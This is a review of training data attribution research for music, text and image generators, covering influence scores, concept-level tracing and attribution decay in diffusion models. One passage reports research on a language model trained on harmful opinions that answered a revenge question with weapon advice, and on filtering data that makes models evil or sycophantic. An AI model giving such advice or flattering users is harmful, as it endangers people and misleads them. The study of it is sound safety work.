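*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (November 2026) reports the most thorough test on music so far. Changheon Han and three colleagues in Gothenburg studied two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, each in two sizes, with between 0.4 and 3.3 billion parameters. They trained each model further on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks with Creative Commons licences. Each model then generated 480 outputs, using eight prompts in each of 12 genres and five random seeds per prompt. Both generators are autoregressive, so the researchers could use the exact probability of each output.

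They calculated influence scores with six methods and three variants of TRAK. Because a few training examples tend to rank near the top for almost every output, the team split each score into parts. They first put the scores for each output on a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then they wrote

score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is a segment's average score over all 480 outputs. The researchers subtracted it from each score, then sorted the outputs into 12 clusters with similar patterns of remaining scores. The group part is the segment's average remaining score within a cluster, and whatever is left is specific to one output. For example, if a segment scores 3 for a song, averages 1 over all outputs and averages 1.5 within the song's cluster, the global part is 1, the group part is 0.5, and the other 1.5 is specific to the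 song.

Each part's global share measures how much it contributes overall. It is the sum of the part's squared values over all segments and outputs, divided by the same sum for the full scores. This table gives the global share for some of the methods. GradDot takes the dot product of the gradients without correcting for curvature, TracIn sums these dot products over four points in training, and LoGra is an influence function with compressed gradients.

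| Method | MusicGen small | MusicGen large | InspireMusic base | InspireMusic 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| TracIn | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| LoGra | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| TRAK | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Across all methods and models, the global share ranged from 1.4% to 65.1%, and the group share ranged from 2.8% to 23.9%, compared with about 2% by chance. With TracIn on the larger InspireMusic model, the two shared parts made up 82% of the total, leaving 18% specific to the particular output. With one variant of TRAK on the larger MusicGen model, they made up about 4%.

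These shares alone don't show that TRAK is more accurate. Random scores would look almost entirely specific, since they have nothing in common from one output to the next. To check whether the parts reflect real influence, the researchers ran deletion tests on GradDot and TRAK. They removed the 3,000 segments (10%) that ranked highest on one part, retrained the model, and compared the probability it gave the outputs with the probability given by a model trained without 3,000 random segments.

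In every case, the outputs that should have become less probable did. The effect of the specific part was how much further the probability fell for the targeted prompt than for other prompts in the same cluster. With TRAK, this extra drop in average probability per token was about 0.7% for the smaller MusicGen model and 2.3% for the smaller InspireMusic model. These effects are small for the loss of a tenth of the new training data, but they were in the expected direction in all three repetitions.

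TRAK's choices had a larger effect than GradDot's in all 12 comparisons across models and parts. This was true even for the global part, which makes up a much smaller share of TRAK's scores than of GradDot's. A method may therefore identify shared influence well when that influence makes up little of its scores.

The clusters also passed the test. When the researchers removed the top segments for one of TRAK's clusters, that cluster degraded most in all 12 cases for the smaller MusicGen model and in 10 of 12 for the smaller InspireMusic model. But it isn't clear what the outputs in a cluster have in common. Two outputs in the same cluster had the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Standard measures of timbre, harmony and frequency content matched somewhat more often, but never more than 28% of the time. The researchers concluded that the clusters are unrelated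 to genre or audio characteristics. They seem weakly related, since some methods matched more than twice as often as chance, but a label such as "folk" or "jazz" would misdescribe them.

Han's team found that segments scored highly for everything when their gradients pointed in a direction that most of the outputs shared. They found little connection between this global influence and the size of the gradient, although previous work had attributed it to segments with unusually large gradients, such as outliers that the model predicts badly. The shared direction suggests that at least some of the shared influence is real, and the deletion tests support this. A segment that helps the model produce plausible music in general would have this kind of influence.

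The tests cover only the fine-tuning. MusicGen and InspireMusic had already learned from other music, which received no scores, so a full account of what influenced an output might look quite different. Repeating the study at a larger scale would also take a lot of computing time, since retraining for the deletion tests took about 830 hours on a single processor, compared with 37 hours for the original fine-tuning.

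### Text

A correct source is easier to define for language models. If a model completes "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou", we can look for training passages that state this fact. *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to test gradient and embedding methods against BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found the right passages more often than either, although it doesn't use the language model.

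The test's design partly explains this result, because a passage that states a fact usually shares words with it, and BM25 ranks passages by shared words. Influence functions can also give high scores to passages with shared wording, as Grosse and colleagues saw in their smaller model, but then they take more computation than a word search and give worse results.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) distinguished passages that state a fact from passages that make a model more likely to give it as an answer. They used an improved gradient method to search the whole training set of an eight-billion-parameter model, which had more than 160 billion tokens. BM25 was still better at finding passages that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the answer more likely. Some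 of these influential passages weren't sources in the ordinary sense, because they didn't contain the fact but reinforced a common name or taught the model what kind of answer to expect.

Influence and factual content agreed more closely in larger models and after more training, in line with Grosse and colleagues' results. However, Chang and colleagues tested influence by training the finished model a little more on each passage and checking whether the answer became more probable, not by retraining the model without the passages. Their test shows what a passage could teach the finished model, but the model might have learned the answer just as well from other passages.

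### Rankings, amounts and single sources

In retraining tests on music models and on image models trained on up to about 100,000 images, the works that a good method ranked highest affected the output more than random works did. Such rankings are therefore good enough to produce a list of candidates for closer examination. The tests don't show which method is best, because the order of the methods changes between studies. On MS-COCO, D-TRAK beat DINO when Wang and colleagues measured the loss, but came slightly behind DINO in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used a different kind of diffusion model.

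The tests are much weaker evidence that the scores measure how much each work contributed. LDS can't detect a wrong scale. If we multiply all the scores in the example of W, X, Y and Z by ten, the predictions keep the same order and the LDS stays at 80%. Adding 100 to every score makes no difference either, because each subset contains the same number of pictures. The influence function for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 would get a perfect result on any test of rankings, although each of its estimates is a quarter too small.

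Some methods rank images better because they discard the size of the gradients. TID scales its gradients to a standard length, and when Liu and colleagues restored the original lengths, its result fell by 6.2%. The resulting scores are useful for sorting images, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean twice the influence of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues tried to convert similarities into percentages. At first, the percentages hardly differed between training images. The researchers then adjusted the conversion so that the exemplars in the AbC benchmark would together receive as close to 100% as possible. A high percentage therefore means that an image looks like the exemplar of a specially trained model. It isn't a measured share of influence, because the conversion assumes that the rest of the training data contributed nothing.

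Identifying a single source is even harder, because influence seems to be spread over many works. Removing the 500 MS-COCO images that the best unlearning method ranked most influential raised the loss by 2.3 more than random removal did, while removing the top 4,000 raised it by 7.2 more. The top 500 accounted for only about a third of the effect of the 4,000, and the test doesn't measure the effect of any single image.

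The segments ranked highest can also depend on how the analyst groups the outputs. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* compares the 50 segments with the highest specific scores when the outputs are grouped by genre and when they are grouped by patterns of influence. The model, the song and the original scores were the same in both cases. Between 20% and 36% of the 50 segments changed for LoGra, FactGraSS and the versions of TRAK, and about half changed for the three simpler methods.

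## Can influence be traced for a single style or concept?

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a pencil drawing of Pikachu. The Pokémon Company would want to know which training pictures the model learned to draw Pikachu from, and would care much less about where it learned to draw in pencil. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show the limits of whole-image attribution. TRAK returned pencil drawings of other things. It estimates influence on the whole picture, and the pencil style affects all of it, so this result isn't exactly a mistake.

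Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, measured this bias. They made 600 pictures, 20 for each of ten Pokémon, ten styles and ten backgrounds, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. Then they generated combinations, such as a watercolour of Eevee in a bamboo forest, and looked at the ten training pictures that D-TRAK ranked highest for each. Of these, 62% matched the style, even though the training set had 20 pictures each for the subject, the style and the background.

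A gradient score is a sum over the model's parameters, and different layers deal with different aspects of a picture. The researchers therefore learned a weight w for each group of parameters j:

score(i) = Σ_j w_j · (contribution of group j)

To find weights for subjects, they generated pictures from prompts that varied the subject and specified nothing else. They then adjusted the weights until the top-ranked training pictures stood out as clearly as possible. This table shows what the top ten training pictures matched, for subjects, styles and backgrounds not used to learn the weights.

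| Weights | Subject | Style | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| Learned for subjects | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Learned for styles | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Learned for backgrounds | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

The weights help, but even the weights for backgrounds return more style matches than background matches. Style and subject evidently share many layers, so giving some layers less weight can't fully separate them.

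### Making the concept the target

The influence formula needs a number that describes the output. Concept-TRAK, from Sony AI and the University of Pennsylvania, chooses one that depends on the concept alone. It takes a noisy picture x_t from partway through generation and runs the model on it twice, once with the full prompt c ("pencil drawing of Pikachu") and once with a prompt c₋ that omits the concept ("pencil drawing"). The difference between the two predictions is

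d = ε_θ(x_t; c) − ε_θ(x_t; c₋)

Both prompts ask for a pencil drawing, so most of the pencil's effect cancels and d mainly contains what "Pikachu" adds. Image generators already use differences like this to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. Concept-TRAK builds a loss from it:

L_concept = ‖ [ε_θ(x_t; c) + λd] − ε_θ(x_t; c) ‖²

The part in square brackets stays fixed while the program computes the gradient, and λ is a constant. This loss matters only because a step against its gradient would change the parameters to make the model put more Pikachu into the picture.

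For each training picture zᵢ, the method builds a similar loss, L_train. In place of d, it uses the change that would bring the model's guess at the finished picture closer to zᵢ. The score is then the influence formula with these two gradients:

score(i) = ∇L_conceptᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L_train(zᵢ)

A training picture scores highly if pushing the model towards that picture also pushes it towards Pikachu.

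Two further changes make the scores less noisy. The method gets noisy versions of each training picture by running the generation process backwards from it, whereas TRAK adds random noise. It also scales the gradient at each step to the same length, so that no noise level dominates. Park and colleagues added the changes one at a time in a test on 48 outputs from the AbC benchmark, which checks whether a method can find the exemplars behind an output. TRAK placed 4% of the exemplars in the top ten. The share rose to 26% with the concept target, 34% after adding the new training loss, 56% after adding the backward runs and 96% after adding the scaling. Most of the improvement came after the concept target was in place, although each change's contribution might differ if they were added in another order.

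Global attribution takes its noisy pictures from many random seeds to find which training pictures taught the model about a concept in general, such as dogs. Local attribution uses only the noise that produced one picture, so it is the version needed to credit that picture's sources. When the picture showed a dog resembling a bulldog, local attribution returned training pictures of dogs resembling bulldogs.

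### Separate lists for separate concepts

Park and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the right answer. They trained a small model on 10,000 pictures of blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then used it to generate a red triangle, which was not in the training data. The sources of the shape should be triangles, and the sources of the colour should be red. In a similar test with photographs of celebrities, they removed every smiling man with glasses from the training data and then generated pictures of smiling men with glasses. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked training pictures had the right attribute.

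| Method | Red triangle: shape | Red triangle: colour | Smiling man with glasses: average of three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| DAS | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% | 60% |

Concept-TRAK's large lead in these tests comes from tracing each concept separately. The older methods produce one list for the whole picture, which limits their scores. No training picture is both red and a triangle, so the two scores for any single list add up to at most 100%. No training photograph has all three attributes, so a single list can average at most 67% on the faces, which is what DAS achieved. When the training data did contain the combination, DAS averaged 96% on the faces and Concept-TRAK 92%. The tests therefore don't show that Concept-TRAK traces influence more accurately in general.

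The older methods can also isolate a concept if they average over many outputs that have little else in common. With 256 generated faces that shared one attribute, DAS and D-TRAK scored 100%, as did Concept-TRAK. But averaging works only for the global question, and it fails if the outputs share a style too. With 256 pictures from the same prompt, such as "cat in the style of graffiti art", DAS got the style right 92.5% of the time but never got the object right. Concept-TRAK scored 95% on style and 100% on the object.

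For the AbC benchmark, Park and colleagues departed from the usual procedure by keeping the model's parameters fixed and training only the embedding of a new word to stand for the exemplars. With 20 such words and 400 generated pictures, Concept-TRAK found far more exemplars among 100,000 LAION images than the whole-image methods. When the researchers averaged over 256 pictures per word, the gap nearly closed, and Concept-TRAK scored 91%, DAS 89.5% and D-TRAK 89%. Concept-TRAK did better than DAS on styles (93% against 81%) but worse on objects (89% against 98%).

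This is a weaker test of influence than the original AbC because the parameters were frozen. The exemplars affected the outputs only through the new word, while the score estimates an effect on the parameters. Finding the exemplars shows that the method can match a word to the pictures that defined it, but not that it can predict what a model would learn from them.

The researchers also tried Stable Diffusion 1.4 with harder prompts, which put Pikachu or the Simpsons in the style of Van Gogh or Picasso. A vision-language model judged whether each returned picture contained the concept. Concept-TRAK got 58% right for both the characters and the styles, while the whole-image methods got none right. For jaguars, it got only 19% right and sometimes returned tigers. Park and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion may have learned this rare animal partly from similar ones, in which case some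 of the tigers are real sources that the test counts as errors. The test checks whether a picture is relevant, not whether it influenced the output, so a search of the captions for "Pikachu" might pass easily without using Stable Diffusion at all.

### Following a picture as it forms

A diffusion model determines different features of a picture at different steps, which gives another way to separate them. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, now known as Journey-TRAK, that attributes each denoising step separately. Generation counts down from step 1,000, which is pure noise, to step 0. The researchers stopped at various steps on the way to a picture of a horse, finished the picture many times with fresh noise, and used a classifier to measure the share of results that showed a horse. That share rose steeply between about steps 650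 and 500, so those steps mattered most for the horse.

To score training pictures at step t, the method takes the model's one-step guess at the finished picture, x̂_t, and measures how well the model can denoise it at that noise level:

m_t = Σ_k ‖ε_k − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x̂_t + σ_t · ε_k, t)‖²

where the ε_k are several samples of random noise. TRAK then estimates how each training picture affects m_t.

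Around step 575, the training pictures with the most positive influence began to show horses. After step 500, those with the most negative influence did too. Georgiev and colleagues explain that the output was by then certain to be a horse, so the negative pictures may have been steering it towards a different coat colour. One training picture can therefore have a positive influence on an output at an early step and a negative influence later, which a single total across all steps would hide.

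To check the scores, they retrained the model for each of 50 pictures, leaving out the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images that scored highest at step 400. They used the retrained model only for steps 400 to 300. This changed the range of possible finished pictures more than removing the images most similar by CLIP or by pixel comparison. The result is evidence that the high-scoring images influenced those steps, but the researchers measured the overall change, not the loss of a single feature such as the horse.

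Later methods are better at attributing a whole picture. On a Stable Diffusion model that Li and colleagues trained further on two art styles, Journey-TRAK had an LDS of 11.6%, compared with 18.4% for TRAK and 30.5% for DAS. Separating the steps also doesn't help when two features form at the same time. Georgiev and colleagues then restrict the calculation to a patch of the picture, which works for an object in one corner but not for a style that covers the whole picture.

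*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* combines the two ideas. Its method, CADT, compares the model's activations with and without the concept at several steps, then ranks training pictures by how closely their sequence of changes matches the output's. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 12,500 paintings in five styles and generated pictures of cats and dogs in those styles. For the 30 pictures that showed both the requested animal and the requested style, the top-ranked painting had the right style 90% of the time, compared with 23% for the best whole-image method. The top-ranked painting had the right animal only 30% of the time. Stable Diffusion could already generate cats and dogs before the further training, so the real sources for the animals may not have been among the candidates.

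### Using a direction inside the model

Concept-TRAK defines a concept by a difference between prompts, but a feature or direction in the activations can serve the same purpose. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, did this with language models. They take a direction v, either from a sparse autoencoder or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The strength of the concept in a text x is f_v(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) stands for the activations at one layer. The influence of a training example z is then

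I_v(z) = ∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

where x_test is a response that the model has given. This is the ordinary influence function with the concept's strength in place of the error on the response.

One of their examples resembles the Pikachu problem. A model trained on harmful opinions answered a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function pointed to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

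Computing I_v for every example is slow, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions. If we ignore the curvature and assume that parameter changes affect the activations for both texts in the same simple way, the formula shrinks to

I_v(z) ≈ v · ∇_a ℓ(z)

This is the change in activations that training on z pushes toward, measured along v. We can approximate it by comparing the activations for the answer in the training data with those for the answer the model would give on its own. Dropping the model's own answer leaves v · a(z), which the paper calls a vector filter. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 and full Concept Influence took 1,170, excluding the time to compute the inverse curvature.

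The vector filter is fast, but it only measures how strongly a training example activates the concept. It does not estimate what the model learned from that example. With a "Van Gogh" direction in an image model, it would act as a style search, returning good imitations along with the originals.

Kowal and colleagues tested their rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on examples selected from four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half was insecure code, dangerous medical advice, extreme opinions or wrong answers to maths problems. A language model scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. In the tests of Qwen for evil, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest worked better than removing those chosen by the other methods. Training only on the worst 10% to 20% could make the model more evil than training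 on everything. The vector filter was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths errors.

The vector filter worked best on a real collection of conversations. Training an older Qwen model on the whole collection raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions.

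These are the strongest retraining results for any concept-level method so far, but they concern broad behaviours of language models and involve removing large groups of examples. An artist's style is a different kind of target, and tracing it would also require a reliable direction. Li's (2026) results on sparse autoencoders suggest that two analysts might not find the same direction.

### Does the concept survive without its examples?

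In an early test on image classifiers, removing the training images with the most influence on a concept did not make the concept harder to detect. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They studied two concepts, snakes and places where fine detail meets a smooth area. For each concept, they trained a probe to detect it in the activations, used TRAK to rank the training images by their influence on the probe, and removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000. They then retrained the networks, and new probes detected both concepts as well as before.

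This result is striking because the removals went up to 10,000 images, while the training data included only about 2,200 photographs of snakes. Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept depends slightly on many examples rather than heavily on a small group. Most examples of a concept also had similar influence scores, which supports this conclusion.

However, the researchers trained the new probes on the same labelled images as before, including any they had removed from the networks' training. A probe can learn to recognise snakes by the scales, curves and colours that a network learned from other photographs. A generator has to produce the concept without a probe trained on labelled examples, and might well be unable to draw Pikachu if its training images never included him. The validation set for the second concept also had only 20 images, too few to reveal a small change.

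Later work fits the idea that concepts have many sources. Park and colleagues avoided removal tests partly because attributes such as glasses are so common that plenty of examples remain after half of the data has gone. They expect a model to keep a concept until few examples are left and then lose it abruptly. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* describes a test that removed every example of a style. The researchers took a balanced set of Japanese ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings, removed one style entirely, retrained the model, and compared it with a model that had lost the same number of random pictures. They calculated

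Δ = (extra error on the removed style) − (extra error on the remaining style)

where "extra" means relative to the random removal. Δ was positive both times, at 0.0013 for ukiyo-e and 0.0015 for post-impressionism. Removing a whole style therefore does harm that style in particular, but a whole style includes the work of many artists. In a second test, the researchers removed the pictures that CADT ranked highest. The retrained models changed more than after random removals, but the test didn't measure whether a particular style had become weaker.

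Whether a model needed one artist's work to learn a style depends on how much work in that style by other artists is in its training data. Suppose a model needs about 200 pictures to learn a watercolour style, and its training data contains 5,000 by 400 painters, none of whom made more than 100. If any one painter's work were removed, at least 4,900 pictures would remain, and the model would still learn the style. A perfect concept-level method could therefore list all 400 painters even though no single painter's work was necessary.

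With a character such as Pikachu, the rights holder can avoid this problem by treating every picture of him as one unit, whoever drew it. An illustrator can't group all watercolours this way, because she has no claim to other artists' work. Showing that her work was necessary would take a leave-one-out test with only her pictures as the unit, and none of these studies ran one for an individual artist. Concept-level attribution can give her a list of candidate sources for the style, excluding pictures that share only the subject.

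## Can outputs still be attributed when the training set is large?

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, ran leave-one-out tests for every artist in two art collections and for every image or person in several others. The more images a model was trained on, the less its outputs changed when any one artist, image or person was left out. They call this attribution decay, and conclude that tracing an output to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's large diffusion models.

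### Removing a unit without retraining

Dai and Gifford avoided retraining by building a generator from which any one unit can be removed after training. The generator, called a diffusion ensemble, is a group of separate diffusion models, or components, each trained on a different selection of the data. At every denoising step, each component predicts the noise in the picture, and the program averages the predictions. To remove a unit, the program switches off every component trained on it and generates the picture again from the same starting noise. The remaining components were never trained on the unit, so the removal is exact, whereas an influence function only estimates the effect of removal.

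The selections must be arranged so that switching off components to remove one unit doesn't remove others as well. For example, there could be four components and six units, with two components seeing each unit.

| Unit | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | seen | seen | – | – |
| Q | seen | – | seen | – |
| R | seen | – | – | seen |
| S | – | seen | seen | – |
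| T | – | seen | – | seen |
| U | – | – | seen | seen |

To remove P, we switch off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on Q, S and U, and component 4 was trained on R, T and U, so together they cover all the other units. This works for every unit because no two units have the same pair of components.

If each unit is used to train k of n components, the ensemble can accommodate n! / (k! (n − k)!) units. For example, four components with two per unit can accommodate six units. Most of the ensembles in Dai and Gifford's 2024 study had 22 components, each trained on about half of the data, which is enough for 705,432 units. The ensembles also work reasonably well as generators. Their scores on a standard measure of image quality rarely differed by much more than a factor of two from those of single models trained on the same images.

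In the small case, removing P also removes half of the components. Before the removal, two components had seen each unit. Afterwards, two have still seen U, but Q, R, S and T have each been seen by only one. The picture may therefore change even if P had no influence on it. If it hardly changes, we can be fairly confident that P mattered little, but a large change is harder to interpret.

### The largest change that any removal causes

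For each generated picture y, Dai and Gifford removed every unit in turn and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius:

radius(y) = maximum over units i of d(y, y₋ᵢ)

where y₋ᵢ is the picture generated without unit i and d is a distance between pictures. They measured distance pixel by pixel and also with embeddings from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. If the radius is small, no single unit was needed for the picture.

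They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), two sets of tiny photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), celebrity photographs (CelebA), and two sets of art (MetFaces and ArtBench). A unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the work of one artist in two. They calculated the radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and found that the average followed an inverse power law:

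average radius ≈ a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of training images and a and b are positive constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in training images divides the radius by the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for OpenCLIP distance, so training-set size explains most of the differences between ensembles in pixels but considerably less of the differences in meaning.

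The radius was also smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest when the researchers looked at each kind of unit separately. For artists, the chance of a difference this large arising at random was below 10⁻²², but the comparison involves only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 works from MetFaces and the other on 50,000 from ArtBench. The two datasets contain different kinds of art, and the MetFaces ensemble produced noticeably blurrier pictures, so the test shows that the radii differ but not that the size of the training set is the reason.

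The MetFaces works came from 744 artists, an average of fewer than two works each, while the ArtBench works in Dai and Gifford's 2024 study came from 2,108 artists, or about 24 each. Removing an artist from ArtBench, the larger set, changed the output less even though it took away more pictures on average.

One picture from the MetFaces ensemble most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work, the ensemble produced a significantly different picture. One picture from the ArtBench ensemble most resembled *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

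### Other possible causes of the decay

Dai and Gifford ran several more experiments to rule out other explanations, and in all of them the radius fell significantly as the training set grew.

| Experiment | Training images | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models retrained from scratch | 256 and 1,024 | Whether the ensemble causes the decay |
| Fixed proportion removed | 256 to 8,192 | Whether the decay occurs only because each unit is a smaller share of the data |
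| Same number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 | Whether the decay occurs only because the model sees each image less often |
| Models that follow text prompts | 712 to 162,770 | Whether the decay also occurs with prompts |
| Models that follow class labels | 256 to 8,192 | Whether the decay also occurs when the user picks a category |

The first experiment used ordinary diffusion models and handwritten digits. The researchers trained one model on 256 images and another on 1,024. For each image in each set, they then trained another model with only that image left out, for a total of 1,282 models. They found the same decay when they repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing.

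The fixed-proportion experiment gives the most insight into the cause. The researchers randomly divided the digits into 96 units at every training set size, so removing one unit took out about three images from a set of 256 or about 85 from a set of 8,192. Although the share was the same, removing the 85 images changed the generated pictures less than removing the three. The model trained on the larger set evidently depended less on any particular one per cent of its data.

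Dai and Gifford also looked for pictures with a radius of exactly zero. Such a radius is practically impossible with ordinary pixel values, because small computational differences always change the picture, so they trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of 3,731 generated pictures, 14 stayed identical whichever unit was missing.

Their 2024 study describes this test. Each unit was used to train a different pair of the ensemble's 20 components, so the ensemble could serve exactly 190 units. The training set had 59,984 images, or about 316 per unit. The 14 pictures therefore didn't depend on any one of these 190 groups of images. But removing a unit switched off only two of the 20 components, whereas most of the other ensembles lost half of theirs, so an identical result was more likely. The 14 pictures are also only 0.4% of the total, so they show that a picture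 can be wholly independent of each unit, but not that this is common.

### How often the closest match is wrong

Dai and Gifford used the same method to test attribution by resemblance. They matched each generated picture to the unit with the most similar training image, removed that unit from the model and generated the picture again. They then repeated the search with the removed unit still among the candidates. If the search returned the same unit, the first match was wrong in the counterfactual sense, because the model could produce the likeness without that unit.

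Removing any unit can disturb the result, so they corrected for this:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the match stays the same after the matched unit is removed, and p₂ is the probability that it stays the same after a different unit, chosen at random, is removed. If the match stays the same for 45 of 100 pictures in the first case and 90 of 100 in the second, the false attribution rate is 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%.

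In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and one on clothing, the rate rose almost without interruption as the training set grew, though at different speeds. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, the photography consultant Paul Melcher concludes that creators should stop basing their cases on resemblance.

That claim is too strong for close copies. The false attribution rate covers every nearest match, however distant, so a vague likeness to one landscape among 50,000 counts as much as a near-perfect copy of a photograph. The rate also counts a match as false if a duplicate takes the removed work's place. If A and A′ are near-duplicates, the search could return A both before and after A is removed, and this method would record a false attribution.

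### Why single works stop mattering

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model needs are spread redundantly over its training data. If a model can learn how light falls on water from thousands of pictures, it can lose any one of them, or all the pictures by any one painter, and still learn the same thing. If they are right, removing duplicates from the training data, which developers do to reduce memorisation, might make outputs easier to attribute. Other kinds of model should also show the same decay, since the redundancy is in the data.

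Studies of models trained on separate data support the idea. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) divided photographs of faces into two sets with no picture in common, trained a model on each, and generated images from the same starting noise. With up to 100 images per set, each model reproduced its own training pictures. With 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any image in either set. This goes much further than a leave-one-out test, because at that size replacing every training image hardly changed the result.

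Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found the same effect with 30,000 small pictures of faces in each set, even when the two models had different architectures. They explain much of it with the simplest possible denoiser, one that is linear:

D(x) = μ + Σ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the noisy picture, σ is the noise level, I is the identity matrix, μ is the average training picture, and Σ is the covariance, a table of how the pixels vary together. The denoiser pulls the noisy picture towards the average, most strongly in directions where the training pictures vary little. It depends on the training data only through μ and Σ, yet its outputs resemble those of the real networks. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and covariance, and any one face contributes very little to either.

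When the researchers then divided the faces so that the two sets had different averages or amounts of variation, the resulting models agreed much less. So individual pictures are replaceable if the remaining data has the same overall statistics. A model trained only on watercolours would probably not agree with one trained only on engravings.

Models trained on different pictures can also differ in fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compares two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. They give similar results when they start from heavy noise but diverge when they remove the last traces of it. Fine texture such as brushwork may therefore depend on particular training pictures more than composition does, although the study used photographs of faces and didn't test this.

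### When a group matters but no member does

The training data can influence an output even when every unit has a small radius. Suppose that the strength of a watercolour style in a model's outputs is n / (n + 200), where n is the number of watercolours in the training data, and that 50 painters each contributed 100. The strength is 0.9615 with all 5,000 watercolours and 0.9608 without one painter's work, a fall of less than 0.001. The falls from removing each painter separately add up to about 0.04, but removing all 50 at once would lower the strength from 0.96 to zero.

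The painters' leave-one-out scores would add up to only 4% of what they contributed together. For the same model, the Shapley value would divide the full 0.96 equally and give each painter about 0.019, 25 times the leave-one-out score.

Dai and Gifford say that their conclusion concerns single units and doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups. They also point out that most attribution methods pass their tests by finding large sets of influential images, so those results don't contradict their own. Their main experiments never remove several units together, but an experiment in their 2024 study used whole classes as units, such as all images of one digit. Removing a class's images from the training set generally made that class appear less often in the outputs.

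Dai made the same point about artists in an interview, saying that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew and a company removed every artwork (Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). Yavuz also asks whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if the training data contained none of Hockney's work. Dai called such cases speculative but said that it could if traces of the painting remained. These might include parodies or pictures that show the painting. In that case, removing Hockney's files would not remove what the model had learned from his painting. Melcher similarly objects in Kaptur that the method removes a file while the work survives in reproductions and crops.

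Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them word for word. When they also deleted text that only partly matched the passages, the share fell to about 1%.

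Most of the passages that the model could still produce after the first deletion had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces elsewhere in the data, or were predictable, such as a sequence of numbers. Producing a passage often didn't require exact copies of it, but nearly always required the larger group of copies and variants. The researchers also showed that someone could exploit this. They trained a model on altered or fragmentary versions of a text, and it completed the original, which was not in the training set in full.

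Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the research on a larger scale in *Train Once, Answer All*, as one of ten experiments in a single training run on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test passages exactly, although none of those passages appeared verbatim in its training data.

These studies concern passages a model can recite, which are a small and unusual part of what language models write. Nobody has measured a counterfactual radius for ordinary text, and MIT describes attribution decay in large language models as an open question.

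### Would the result hold for commercial generators?

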